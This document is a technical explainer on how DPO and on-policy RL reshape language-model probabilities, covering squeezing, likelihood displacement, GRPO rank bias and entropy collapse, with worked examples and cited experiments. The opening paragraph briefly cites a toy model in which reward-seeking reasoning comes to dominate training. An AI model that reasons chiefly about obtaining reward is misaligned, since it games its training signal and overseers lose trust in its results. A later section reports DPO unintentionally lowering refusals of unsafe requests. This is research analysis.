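A strategy that starts out rare can still overtake more common ones during training if it is useful in many environments. Suppose a general strategy appears in 1% of samples in each of 100 environments, while each environment also has its own special trick that appears in 50%. If all of them have the same advantage and the general strategy has one logit shared across environments, its total push is 100 × 0.01 = 1, compared with 0.5 for each trick, so it gains faster despite being rarer in every environment.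 *Physics of RL*, a forum post, describes a similar trade-off in a toy model of reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks about how to get reward. With enough extra variety in training, such reasoning came to dominate even from a lower starting probability.

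## How DPO weights its pairs and where the removed probability goes

In policy gradients, likely outputs get larger updates on average because they are sampled more often. DPO in its usual off-policy form doesn't have this effect, because it trains on a fixed set of answers, often written by people or other models, and uses each pair equally often however probable its answers are. If DPO still reinforces likely outputs, the cause must be either the weight it gives each pair or the way softmax redistributes probability after an update.

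### The weight on each pair

DPO's loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ is β times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is fixed, so a step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

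The bracketed term pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with equal strength. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Later in training, a pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, and one with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.95.

This weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on how likely the answers are, so a pair of common answers starts with the same weight as a pair of very rare ones. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive a formula in which the change in an answer's probability is proportional to that probability, and conclude that DPO is sensitive to where it starts. But the proportionality comes from the chain rule, so it holds for any method, and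 on its own it leaves the odds between answers unchanged.

### Pushing down a single option

The downward push is where likely options gain an advantage. Take a single next-token distribution in which every option has its own logit. As with a penalised sample in the policy gradient, a step of size η against option $l$ lowers that option's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its probability:

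$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=l]\big)$$

The table shows the effect of steps of size 1 on a distribution over four options. The last column combines a push up on C with a push down on D.

| | Before | Push D down | Push A down | Push C up and D down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
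| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Odds of A to B | 3.5 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |

Pushing D down takes less than one percentage point from D, yet A gains ten points. The rest comes from B and C, which nobody had marked as bad. If A and B are equally good, this is sharpening. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect. A step of 1 is far larger than a real update, but even with very small steps, A gains about eight times what D loses.

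The same step against A instead flattens the distribution, because the most common option loses probability and B, C and D all gain.

For small steps there is a simple rule for which options rise. Option $i$ gains probability if

$$p_i + p_l > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right-hand side is the chance that two independent samples match, which is 0.54 here. When D is punished, the left-hand side is 0.71 for A and only 0.21 for B, so A rises and B falls. When A is punished, even D rises, because its left-hand side is 0.71. In an even distribution, everything except the punished option rises. Squeezing is therefore worst when the distribution is already peaked and the rejected option is already unlikely, as is often the case in language models. Ren and Sutherland proved that in this setting the punished option always falls and the most likely of the other options always rises.

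DPO's weight offers little protection because it shrinks as the policy separates a pair better than the reference model did, regardless of how improbable the rejected answer is. A pair whose rejected answer the model would never have written still starts with a weight of 0.5, like any other pair. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) makes a related point about models that also take images as input. It attributes squeezing in these models to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already handles well and whose gradients the shrinking weight often fails to suppress.

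### When the two pushes cancel

DPO never pushes an answer down without pushing another one up. An upward push on option $w$ changes the logits by $\eta(\mathbf{1}[i=w] - p_i)$. Adding the downward push on $l$ gives

$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i=w] - \mathbf{1}[i=l]\big)$$

The terms in $p_i$ cancel, so only the logits of the preferred and rejected options change. The odds between A and B in the last column of the table therefore stay at 3.5 to 1, which means DPO causes no squeezing in a single shared softmax.

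The preferred and rejected answers share a softmax only up to the first token where they differ. Suppose the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe". At the second token, both pushes act on the distribution that follows "I", and they cancel as above. After that, the upward push acts only on what follows "I think" and the downward push only on what follows "I don't", so squeezing applies in full to the distributions after "I don't".

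The same network produces the distribution for every context, so distorting the one after "I don't" also changes those in similar contexts. If each context had its own parameters, the distortion would hardly matter, because a model that avoids "I don't" would rarely reach that context. In a long rejected answer, nearly all tokens come after the point where it diverges from the chosen one, and a dataset contains thousands of rejected answers, so training distorts many distributions this way.

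In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) tested whether the effect still occurs when training uses pairs. Ren trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of 16 to predict each token from the one before it. The preferred and rejected sequences were equally long and uniformly random, so there was no preference to learn. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while training on pairs, with upward and downward pushes of equal strength, made them noticeably more peaked. An upward push raises one particular token and takes most of the probability from whichever token is currently most probable, so upward pushes on different tokens spread probability out. Downward pushes on different tokens mostly raise the same token, the most probable one. That token could change during training, so the test shows that probability concentrates, but not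 that it always concentrates on the token that was most probable at the start.

### Tracking the probability in real models

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in six small language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 pairs from each of two standard preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probability of answers that the models never trained on, such as paraphrases of the preferred and rejected answers, answers to other questions, and the preferred answer with its words shuffled.

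During SFT, the preferred answer's log-probability rose from about −130 to −90. During DPO, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widened as intended, but after a while the log-probabilities of both answers fell, as did those of every other response on the list. Paraphrases of the preferred answer fell more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one, so the models had learned something about the preference. Even the shuffled word sequences, which resemble neither answer, fell faster than they had under SFT at the same learning rate.

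To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). For a 100-token answer, the typical top token's probability would rise from 0.32 to 0.53. The other probabilities also fell faster when the model had gone through more SFT before DPO. This fits the theory, since longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected answers less likely.

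The top token is whichever token is most likely at the time of measurement, so its probability could rise even if DPO had replaced the model's original top tokens with new ones. Jian and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking one fixed output. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model, then trained it to prefer the five most likely correct answers over five incorrect ones. They left the model's most likely output out of the training data, but its probability still rose, along with those of the correct answers. Squeezing would produce this rise, but the experiment used only one prompt, and the network could also have raised the probability of an output resembling the preferred answers by generalising from them.

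Ren and Sutherland propose training on both the preferred and the rejected answers during SFT, then running DPO as usual. The extra training makes the rejected answers more probable before DPO starts, since pushing down an answer does the most damage when it is already improbable. They tested this on a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters and had two AI judges compare the answers from the new pipeline with those from the ordinary one. The table gives the share of comparisons that the new pipeline won.

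| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected after training on bad answers, but better afterwards. The comparison left out answers that had degenerated into repetition. Ren's thesis warns that if the rejected answers contain harmful material, the first stage teaches it to the model, and DPO may not fully remove it.

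### How both answers can lose probability

The fall in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement, and squeezing is only one possible cause. The DPO loss itself allows it. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.3, the rejected answer 0.3 and a third answer, absent from the data, 0.4. One policy changes these to 0.54, 0.06 and 0.40, and another changes them to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. Both policies have odds of 9 to 1 between preferred and rejected, so DPO gives them the same loss, even though the preferred answer's probability falls under the second.

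Under the second policy, the implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is positive for the unseen answer and negative for the preferred one, so DPO has in effect rewarded an output that no rater saw. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) proved in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that the loss can reach its minimum with nearly all the probability on answers that appear nowhere in the data. Preference accuracy, the usual measure of success, does not detect this. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines it as how often the policy has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and both policies score perfectly.

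Whether the preferred answer actually falls depends on how much the two answers' gradients overlap. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of their log-probabilities. For a small step,

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx C\big(g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times β and the pair's weight. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this dependence gradient entanglement. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is 3, the preferred answer rises by 1 unit and the rejected one falls by 6. If the overlap is 5, the preferred answer falls by 1 and the rejected one by 4. The margin widens in both cases. When the preferred answer has the longer gradient, a large overlap can make both answers rise instead. Yuan and colleagues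 found that the rejected gradient was often the longer one, which is why both answers usually fall.

Overlap is large when the two answers in a pair share words. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", DPO raised the probability of the correct one. When they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", the correct answer's probability fell, and it fell further when "based on my judgement" was added to both.

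The shared words cause the drop. DPO pushes the probability of "sentiment" up after "Positive" and down after "Negative", and the network treats the two contexts as nearly the same. Suppose the network gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.95 in the first context and 0.90 in the second. The upward push on the logit is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 and the downward push is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. If both act on the same logit, the net push is downward, and each further shared word adds to the drop.

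### Probability can go to an unlikely answer

Yuan and colleagues also proved that the preferred answer's probability rises when both answers are single tokens, but their proof assumes that only the network's last layer changes. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained whole networks on single-token answers and found large drops in the preferred answer's probability. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They ran SFT on the preferred word, then DPO on one prompt at a time. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

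A network represents the context as a vector, called the hidden state, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of the hidden state and that token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the logit of any token whose vector points in a similar direction, regardless of what the token means.

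A one-dimensional example reproduces the result. In it, "Yes" is at +1, "No" is at −1 and "Never" is at −2. A unit step of training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1, which changes the three logits by +1, −1 and −2, respectively.

| | Yes | No | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| After one step | 29% | 68% | 3% |
| After two steps | 76% | 24% | 0.4% |

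"No" pulls further ahead of "Never" at each step, as the loss demands, and "Yes" wins.

"Yes" started as the least likely of the three and gained because of where its vector lies, so this is not a rich-get-richer effect. Razin and colleagues proved that in the single-token case, a token's gain in log-probability depends on how well its vector aligns with the difference, apart from a term that is the same for all the other tokens. Jian and colleagues state a theorem that the probability the preferred answer loses flows mainly to the model's most likely output. The theorem cannot hold in general, because in this example the preferred answer was itself the most likely. A drop in the preferred answer's probability is therefore not evidence of sharpening until someone has checked which answers gained.

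For longer answers Razin and colleagues derived a measure of risk, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden states along each answer to get two vectors, $H_w$ and $H_l$. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers in similar ways. Ranking 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by how far the probability of the preferred answers fell. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the preferred answers more probable. Earlier work had proposed the number of differing words as the warning sign, but it did not predict the drops.

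Displacement can cause the opposite of what the training was meant to achieve. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each generate two answers to every unsafe request, marked refusals as better than compliance, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. The share of training prompts that the models refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another repeats the "No" and "Never" experiment with full-length answers, and the probability went to compliance. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead.

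### Protecting the preferred answer

Many of the proposed fixes leave the upward push alone and weaken the downward one. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - g\,\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right), \qquad g = \sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big)$$

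Here $s$ measures how probable the rejected answer still is. In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, with τ = 0.10 and α = 50. The gate leaves the push almost unchanged when $s$ is 0.20, halves it at 0.10, and reduces it to about 8% at 0.05. The other version uses the answer's 10th-percentile token probability, so a few very improbable tokens are enough to weaken the push.

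The gate also indirectly affects the pair's weight. Once the rejected answer has fallen below its reference probability, a smaller $g$ reduces the margin, so the pair keeps more of its weight and continues to raise the preferred answer's probability. If the gate were fully closed, the loss would only raise the preferred answer's probability, much as SFT does.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several methods on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH. The table gives changes in log-probability since SFT, where "unrelated" covers responses other than the preferred and rejected ones.

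| | Growth of the gap | Preferred answers | Unrelated responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both answers, then DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated, by average token | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gated, by rarest tokens | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

A log-probability change of −11.9 makes a preferred answer about 150,000 times less likely, although in a 100-token answer that is only about 11% less likely per token. The top tokens gained 5.9 over the same DPO run. Ren and Sutherland's remedy, in the second row, preserved some of the unrelated responses but did not help the preferred ones.

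The gated methods' smaller losses on unrelated responses don't seem to come only from training less. They did widen the gap less than DPO, but IPO, which aims for a fixed, finite gap, reached the same gap of 8.5 as the first gated version and still lost far more on those responses. It is less clear whether the gate has to single out improbable answers. Cal-DPO, which ties each answer's implied reward to a fixed target, did nearly as well without targeting them. The second gate never drops below 0.44, so at most it roughly halves the downward push. But DPO-Shift, which weakens that push by the same factor for every pair, barely helped. A run with a constant factor of about a half would show how much the targeting contributes.

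Better probabilities seem to have produced somewhat better answers. Two AI judges preferred the gated versions in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52% to 69%. The comparisons used only 30 prompts, so the smaller leads could easily be chance.

Other proposals change different parts of the method. *ACPO* (2026) constrains the two sides of the loss unequally in models that take images. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence from which DPO derives its loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small parameter changes that both raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's, which the ordinary gradient does not guarantee. Jian and colleagues combine DPO with SFT and add a penalty whenever the rejected answer's gradient has a larger norm than the preferred one's.

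The oldest remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred answer. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on summarising forum posts, all four methods with such a term raised the preferred answer's probability, while plain DPO lowered it. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, adding the SFT loss stopped refusals from dropping, but filtering the data raised them further.

An added SFT loss and a gate both make the upward push on the preferred answer stronger than the downward push on the rejected one, so the terms in $p_i$ no longer cancel in a shared softmax. If the downward push has strength $g$ and the upward push has strength 1, every other logit changes by $-(1-g)\,p_i$, and the most likely of these other options has its logit lowered the most. This reverses squeezing but doesn't guarantee more variety, because the preferred answer may come to dominate, as it can in ordinary SFT.

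### How general is the effect?

The amount of squeezing varies widely between models. In Mouiche and Bahi's runs on Anthropic-HH, DPO lowered the preferred answers by 11.9 in Pythia-410M and 6.2 in Qwen1.5-7B, but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's preferred answers rose by 1.1. Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B are similar in size, so size cannot fully explain the variation, and nobody has yet identified why LLaMA-7B is squeezed so little.

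A larger β limits how far a pair can separate before its weight becomes negligible. After the gap in log-probability has grown by 14.5, as in the Pythia run, a pair's weight is 0.46 at β = 0.01 and 0.19 at β = 0.1, but less than one in a million at β = 1. A small β therefore lets the downward pushes continue much longer. A large β limits only the gap, so both answers can still become less likely together.

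Squeezing also depends on where the rejected answers come from. Suppose training punished each option as often as the policy produced it. In the four-option example, A's logit would then rise on average by 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007 from punishing D and by 0.203 from punishing B or C, and fall by 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 from punishing A itself. These changes sum to zero, as they do for every other option. Squeezing therefore requires rejected answers that are rarer under the policy than in the data, as off-policy answers usually are.

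DPO can even spread probability out when the rejected answers include ones the model already gives high probability. In Ren and Sutherland's modified pipeline, SFT made the rejected answers likely before DPO began. On Anthropic-HH, the probability of the top tokens then dropped sharply at the start of DPO, whereas it rose in the ordinary pipeline. On UltraFeedback, it still rose, but more slowly than in the ordinary pipeline. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that OLMo-2 wrote slightly less predictable stories after DPO than after SFT alone, which is also consistent with some flattening.

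Displacement can happen even with on-policy pairs. The refusal experiment used the models' own answers, and the drop came from the similarity between those answers. When Razin and colleagues instead trained on human-rated answers from a range of other models, the preferred answers became more likely and the models continued to refuse.

On-policy sampling also restores the advantage that more frequent answers lose with a fixed dataset. Suppose answers A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A and B are equally good, and C is worse. If the model samples both answers in each pair, 24% of pairs compare A with C and 8% compare B with C. A is therefore pushed up three times as often as B, just as in the policy gradient.

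Unlike the plain policy gradient, DPO weights pairs in a way that can counteract A's lead over B. Another 24% of pairs compare A with B, and fair raters would choose each half the time. Once A has pulled ahead of B relative to the reference model, the pairs that B wins get more weight, so on balance these comparisons pull the odds back. This works only if each answer wins about half of these comparisons in the training data. Razin and colleagues used a reward model to pick between two answers of the same type, which is a practical way to build a dataset. If such a model consistently gives the more familiar wording a higher score, the same comparisons push A further ahead.

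## Training on the model's own samples and the loss of exploration

In on-policy training, the policy generates outputs, training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. Even a good output gets no reward if the policy never samples it.

With GRPO, even a sampled success may teach the policy nothing, because a group whose outputs all get the same score has no nonzero advantages. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent samples contains both successes and failures with probability

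$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With groups of 32, a problem that the policy solves half the time nearly always gives a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of a mixed group is 28%, and at 0.1% it is 3%. Mixed groups are just as rare for problems that the policy nearly always solves, but the missing updates do little harm there, because the relative odds of different correct answers stay the same without them. On very hard problems, the missing updates prevent learning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes standard RLVR's tendency to stay within the base model's limits to this lack of successful attempts to reinforce on the problems that most need new approaches. Some recipes discard unmixed groups and keep sampling until the batch is full, which saves computation but fills the batch with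 problems of medium difficulty.

### Pass@N and rare solutions

A common measure of exploration is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^N$, and a benchmark score averages this over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@512 matters in fields such as formal mathematics, where a program checks every attempt and one valid proof is enough.

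Suppose training raises a problem's success rate by a fifth of its value. If the rate was 50%, pass@1 rises by ten points, but pass@512 was already almost 100% and can barely improve. If the rate was one in 512, pass@1 hardly changes, while pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. In general, a small proportional increase in $p$ improves pass@N in proportion to $Np(1-p)^{N-1}$, which is largest at $p = 1/N$. Better results at large N therefore require training to increase the probability of solutions that come up about once in N attempts.

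Pass@N can also fall while accuracy rises. Suppose a model has success rates of 30% and 1% on two problems, and training changes these to 60% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to about 30%, but average pass@256 drops from 96% to 61%. On any single problem, a higher success rate improves pass@N at every N, so a trained model that does worse than its base model at large N must have become worse at some problems. Since the update for a given problem raises its own success rate on average, the decline probably comes from updates for other problems, which change the same network parameters. This loss of coverage can occur without any change in the odds between two correct answers to the same prompt.

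### Rank bias in theorem proving

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, studied this in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO in one pass over 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs of each. On 200 held-out theorems, GRPO clearly improved pass@N for N from 1 to 16. The advantage shrank as N grew further, and at the largest N, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original model.

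Andre He and colleagues took the samples for the first 800 training problems and ranked the samples for each problem by probability under the initial model. They then counted how often a correct proof at each rank had become more probable by the end of training. Correct proofs near the top of the ranking usually had, but the least likely ones almost never had. The researchers call this rank bias.

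The ranking uses the probability of the whole proof, so long proofs tend to rank last, and the pattern might partly reflect a bias against length. Length cannot be the only explanation, because the same rank bias appeared in a toy replication where every output is a single action. In the replication, a small network takes ten numbers as input and picks one of 128 actions, each with a hidden vector. It receives a reward of 1 if the product of the input and the action's vector exceeds a threshold. GRPO improved pass@N for every N up to 32 at the training threshold, but pass@32 fell during training at stricter thresholds, which fewer actions meet.

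He and colleagues point out that the GRPO objective does not favour likely solutions. Clipping stops a correct sample from contributing once its probability has risen by about 20%. That rise is a smaller absolute change for a rare sample, so rare proofs should, if anything, be easier to raise. He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes the bias towards likely solutions, but they do not identify the mechanism. It could be the probability-weighted update. Shared parameters could also be responsible, since a proof built from common steps gains from updates on many other theorems and an unusual proof seldom does.

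Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays less for correct proofs that the policy already finds likely:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise, and the likeliest sample in the group has rank 0. In a group of four with correct proofs at ranks 0 and 3, ordinary GRPO gives both an advantage of +1. The new reward gives the proof at rank 0 an advantage of +0.77 and the one at rank 3 an advantage of +1.21. He et al. write that correctness still determines the direction of every update, but this fails in groups with few errors. If 31 of 32 proofs are valid and the invalid one is the least likely, the average reward is 0.84. The likeliest proof gets only 0.75, so the update lowers its probability even though it is correct.

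Taking several update steps on each batch also helped. The first steps push likely proofs to the clipping limit, and then only the rarer ones still contribute to the update. The table shows how many training theorems each version solved with 32 attempts at each. Each theorem appears only once in training, so these are in effect unseen problems.

| | Steps per batch | KL weight | Solved, of 9,600 |
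| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | – | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| Extra steps | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| Extra steps | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

Every improved version also used a stronger KL penalty. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone kept pass@N from falling at large N but did not substantially improve on the base model, so it cannot explain the whole improvement. The combination in the last row reversed the rank bias. In that run, the number of distinct proofs dropped at first and then recovered, whereas it declined steadily in the others. Extra steps left the bias in place but strengthened reinforcement enough to make rare proofs more likely too. Each extra step took about 70 seconds, in addition to the 120 seconds needed to generate and check a batch, and four steps made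 training unstable.

Ordinary GRPO doesn't always cause this damage. In the same paper, DeepSeek's own prover, which started from the same model and also went through GRPO, had a pass@128 of 87.5% on the held-out theorems, up from 83.1% before reinforcement learning. The best recipe from He and colleagues, trained on 11,000 theorems, reached 88.8%, a lead within the error bars.

### Entropy and the covariance rule

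Distinct proofs are easy to count in Lean, but elsewhere researchers more often track the entropy of the next-token distribution. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without a KL penalty. Entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps.

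A short calculation explains the direction. The derivative of a softmax distribution's entropy with respect to the logit $z_i$ is $-p_i(\log p_i + H)$, and $-H$ is the average of $\log p$. A small change in the logits therefore changes the entropy by

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{i\sim p}\big(\log p_i,\ \Delta z_i\big)$$

Under the natural policy gradient, the change in a token's logit, $\Delta z_i$, is proportional to the token's advantage. Under the ordinary policy gradient, it is proportional to the advantage times the token's probability. Entropy falls when likely tokens have high advantages and rises when rare tokens do. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between log-probability and logit change stayed mostly positive throughout training.

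A positive covariance between log-probability and advantage is not by itself evidence of sharpening. For the policy with A at 0.6 and B and C at 0.2 each, the covariance is +0.13 if C is the wrong answer. Entropy then falls, even under the natural gradient, which leaves the odds of A to B at 3 to 1. If A is the wrong answer, the covariance is −0.26 and entropy rises. A competent model's likely answers are mostly good, so correcting its errors usually lowers its entropy.

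Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve linking entropy to validation performance $R$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The term $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the policy is effectively choosing among, and the coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. These two coefficients were enough to describe more than 200 measurements in a run. At zero entropy the curve ends at $b - a$, which the researchers interpret as a ceiling, reached when the policy has traded all its entropy for reward. The fit alone doesn't establish such a trade, because accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, and a simple curve can relate any two quantities that do so.

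Intervening on entropy is a better test. Their two methods are Clip-Cov, which drops the gradients of a small share of high-covariance tokens, and KL-Cov, which puts a KL penalty on the tokens with the highest covariance. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for a training library, they report that when GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times higher. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 38.6% with GRPO and 40.6% with KL-Cov for a 7-billion-parameter model, and 45.8% and 52.2% for a 32-billion one. The ceiling therefore depends on the training recipe, and a shortage of exploration seems to have held back the larger model more. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) objects that the covariance estimate unreasonably assumes that different states are equivalent, and that the method penalises some tokens that are useful for exploration.

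### Learning only from errors

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two halves of the signal separately by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, either reinforcing only its correct answers or penalising only its errors. The table gives pass rates in per cent on two sets of competition problems, MATH and AIME 2025.

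| | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Errors only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model trained only by penalizing its wrong answers became nearly as accurate as one trained with GRPO, and its MATH accuracy at 256 attempts did not fall. Reinforcing only correct answers lowered that accuracy by almost six points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts deserve less weight because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Entropy followed the same order, staying close to the base model's when training used only errors, falling gradually under GRPO and PPO, and falling quickly when training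 used only correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the form of the gradient. A penalty on a sampled token shifts probability to the model's next most likely tokens. The same redistribution causes squeezing, but on-policy penalties offset that effect because they fall mostly on likely tokens. In their analysis, the penalty also scales with $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. A token at 0.99 gets about 4% of the penalty that a token at 0.5 gets, so the model keeps ordinary grammar even when it appears in wrong answers. The updates stop once the model stops making errors.

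The two objectives, as Zhu and colleagues write them, differ only by a constant, because raising the total probability of correct answers lowers the total probability of errors by the same amount. With exact gradients they would train the same model, so the difference in results must come from how training estimates and applies the gradient. Suppose the model has only two answers left, A and B, and both are correct. Training on errors makes no further change, and neither does GRPO. Training on correct samples still raises the probability of whichever answer is sampled, so sampling noise can lead the model to give only one of them.

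A second experiment used Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode for long reasoning switched off. Penalising errors raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on, and GRPO did about as well. Reinforcing correct answers alone brought no improvement. The model already had the ability before training, so the experiment tested only which methods could bring it out.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

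Researchers have disputed whether that is true of RLVR in general since *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at small N, but the base models consistently overtook them as N reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models sample existing solutions more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, extended what a model could solve.

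With hundreds of attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 25 of these, 24 with at least one sound argument, and the trained model solved 25, 23 with at least one. Guessing therefore does not explain the result, and it is even less plausible in programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests.

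However, every solution is "existing" in the base model in a formal sense, because softmax gives every possible text a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues accept that an astronomical number of samples would find any solution, so they look at budgets such as 128 or 1,024. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, separates this formal limit from the narrower range of outputs that finite sampling reaches. If training raises a proof's frequency from one in a billion samples to one in ten, it has only redistributed probability, but users would probably call the result a new ability.

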